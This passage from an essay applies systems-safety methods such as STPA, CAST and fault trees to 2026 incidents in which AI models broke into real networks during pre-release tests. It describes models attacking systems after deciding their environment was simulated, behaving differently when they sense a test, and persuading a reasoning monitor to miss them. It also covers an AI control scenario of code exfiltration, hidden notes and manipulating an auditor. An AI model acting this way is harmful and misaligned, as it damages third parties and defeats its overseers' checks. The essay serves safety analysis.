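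Researchers can run that test in a way that was impossible in the earlier accidents. Anthropic could restart a model from a chosen point in an incident, change the evidence it saw and observe what it did. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

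In July Anthropic had pointed out that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself, which would fit a pattern of newer models behaving better. But when researchers used the same technique to restart that model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. An ordinary accident investigator, who sees only what happened once, could easily have based a recommendation on that stop.

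To do a rerun, an investigator needs access to the model, which usually requires the company's cooperation. A rerun is also a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it recognises this. In Anthropic's tests, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the drop from 80% to 30% does not show how they would behave on the real internet. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about the newer models because the models may have learned to behave better, or may have noticed that someone was testing them.

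Companies also replace their models within months. An explanation of why Mythos 5 misjudged the evidence may not apply to its successor, but confusion over who checks the network could persist through several replacements. That is a good reason for analysts to spend at least as much time on the organisation as on the model.

A model's reasoning can also mislead other controllers. Anthropic tested whether one of its newer automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. As in the insulin overdose, the second check relied on the first one's mistake. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions while a test is running, reliably caught this behaviour.

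### Looking for hazards before an accident

Researchers had begun to apply STPA to this kind of AI before the 2026 incidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an imaginary AI company that uses a language model as a research assistant. The assistant can read and change the company's code and visit web pages, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The scenario comes from work on "AI control", safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them.

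Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then analyzes one loss, the company losing valuable code, and one hazard that could cause it, the assistant sending that code outside the company. The safety constraint is that the assistant must not do this. The control structure includes the user, the assistant, a less capable but trusted model that monitors it, a human auditor, and a team that can shut everything down. Mylius picks four unsafe control actions from a longer list and works out how each could arise.

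| What goes wrong | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The safeguards team is slow to shut the assistant down after an attempted leak | Research managers want to finish an urgent project, and the team cannot overrule them |
| The assistant remembers earlier tasks after a command to erase its memory | A software bug leaves some memory in place, and nothing confirms the erasure |
| The auditor approves a malicious piece of work | The assistant can communicate with the auditor and is persuasive |
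| The assistant hides notes to itself in ordinary files | The file checks miss small, frequent changes |

The delayed shutdown best shows the method's value. Even if every technical part worked, including the leak detector, the code could still get out because the people who saw the danger lacked the authority to order a shutdown. An analyst who looked only for weaknesses in the model would probably miss this.

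Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The study supports this claim but doesn't show how often STPA finds such causes. It compares the results with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was never meant to be complete, and no second team analysed the scenario using another method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes and recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers.

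Mylius cites a pilot at Google that took modest effort for a large company. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, John Thomas, who co-wrote the pilot report, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the judgement about prevention was made after the incidents were known.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers analysts a general list of factors to look for. It covers each part of the control loop in the simplest arrangement, where people supervise a system that contains an AI. Many of the factors concern false process models held by the supervisors. They may believe that an AI pursues the goal they intended when training has given it a slightly different one, underestimate its abilities,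 or fail to realise that it behaves well only when it detects a test.

Other entries concern supervisors who understand the danger but do not act. A company may depend on an AI too much to switch it off, or it may relax its precautions after a quiet period that was due to luck. Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chat messages. They found it easy to apply but did not compare it with any other approach. They also left out managers and regulators, the levels that matter most to Leveson, except to note that these affect the constraints the supervisors work under.

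Both studies left out the phase in which the 2026 incidents happened. Mylius excluded work done before the assistant goes into use, and Barrett and colleagues covered only the operation of a finished system. Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during pre-release tests, in environments built by another company. An STPA of that arrangement would probably have included "testers start a run before anyone has checked that the network is sealed", a standard timing entry. However, such an entry is much easier to write after an incident, as with the dry catalyst at Moerdijk.

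*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) draws on three kinds of real projects: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use to plan films. It found that STPA's main steps carry over to AI but need adapting, because some models are opaque, their abilities are uncertain and their outputs are hard to classify as safe or unsafe. People disagree about whether an image is harmful, as they would not about whether a crashed aircraft is a loss, so the analyst has to decide whose losses count before starting.

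Rismani and colleagues chose these cases partly because they could work closely with the developers. For the insulin project, they met researchers monthly for eight months. Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to a leading AI company. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's investigators an initial eight weeks to speak with employees, who may share confidential information. If METR uses that access to ask about management decisions as well as the models, it could fill many of the gaps in the CAST table.

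### Fault trees, databases and shares of blame

Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". As examples of methods for analyzing a single incident, they give a fault-tree analysis and a framework for AI agents that draws on human factors research. They do not mention CAST or the AcciMap in that part of their review. However, Kroll and colleagues, whose argument for STAMP is discussed below, cite several studies that use systems theory to examine how AI can fail.

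A fault tree for the 2026 tests might show three conditions that had to combine: an open connection, a model that attacks what it finds, and a monitor that misses the attack. If the connection is open in one run in 100, the model attacks a real system in one in ten of those runs, and the monitor misses one attack in 20, multiplying these rates gives five undetected attacks in 100,000 runs.

The multiplication assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the argument that leads the model to attack also persuades the monitor, the monitor might miss four attacks in five, which would raise the expected number of missed attacks from five to 80. An engineer can include a shared cause like this in a fault tree only if they already know about it. STPA is more likely to reveal it, because the analyst has to ask where the monitor gets its information.

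The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm from the public and the press, so researchers can look for patterns across many cases. But databases use different definitions of an incident, and not all include near misses. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. A short press report also rarely explains why a manager accepted a risk. If a database had an entry for each of Anthropic's incidents, a researcher could see that four break-ins happened during tests built by one partner. That pattern would be useful, but the researcher would still need an investigation to learn what the partner and Anthropic had assumed about each other.

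*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to assign responsibility among machines and people who work together. Each command carries a digital signature, and the system reruns the event without a given command to see whether the harm would have been prevented. If two robots each send a command that would have caused an injury on its own, each robot receives a score of one half. The scores measure degrees of responsibility and need not add up to one.

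This could help an insurer or a court, which CAST is not designed to do. But the method depends on a complete record, and its reruns are exact only if investigators can reproduce the model and its surroundings precisely. It also cannot trace influences outside the recorded messages. For example, a manager's decision to save money on monitoring would not appear unless someone had sent it through the same system.

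### When an analysis looks like proof

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the broadest case for applying STAMP to AI. They argue that AI companies treat safety as a property of the model and measure it with test scores, although accidents also depend on managers, incentives and the setting in which people use the model. They value STAMP because it covers all of these in one analysis and encourages designers to try to remove a hazard before adding controls against it. For example, disconnecting a test environment from the internet removes a hazard, while monitoring the connection for misuse adds a control.

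The 2026 incidents support much of this argument. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe, and even the safest model would have been in a badly sealed environment. But the large difference between models in the simulated exercise is a reason to keep working on the models as well. Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss such work, though they consider it less important than most AI companies would.

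They also raise an objection to their own proposal. An analysis covers only what the analyst puts inside its boundary, and a more detailed diagram makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. Suppose an AI company had carried out Mylius's analysis in full, fixed every problem it found, and shown its board an impressive control structure and a long list of closed actions. Its models could still have broken into real companies during outside tests, because those tests were not in the diagram.

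The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that added controls can make a complex system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues instead side with Leveson, who thinks that a control helps if the designers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Since July, Anthropic has added stronger isolation, new rules for outside testers and classifiers that block suspicious actions. Whether these reduce the risk will depend partly on whether anyone keeps checking that they still work.

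Mylius answers the objection by proposing that companies use STPA to check their other safety work, not replace it. Kroll and colleagues want more research on whether the method suits AI, including whether engineering terms can capture social harms such as discrimination. They also stress that an analysis achieves little if managers can ignore it. They point to large websites, where managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept and engineers can delay new features when the site exceeds it. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but the practice makes that harder.

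An AI company could similarly commit to starting no security test until a named person has confirmed that the network is sealed. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify this before every test. The practices it published in August do not name anyone who would stop a test if a partner skipped the check.
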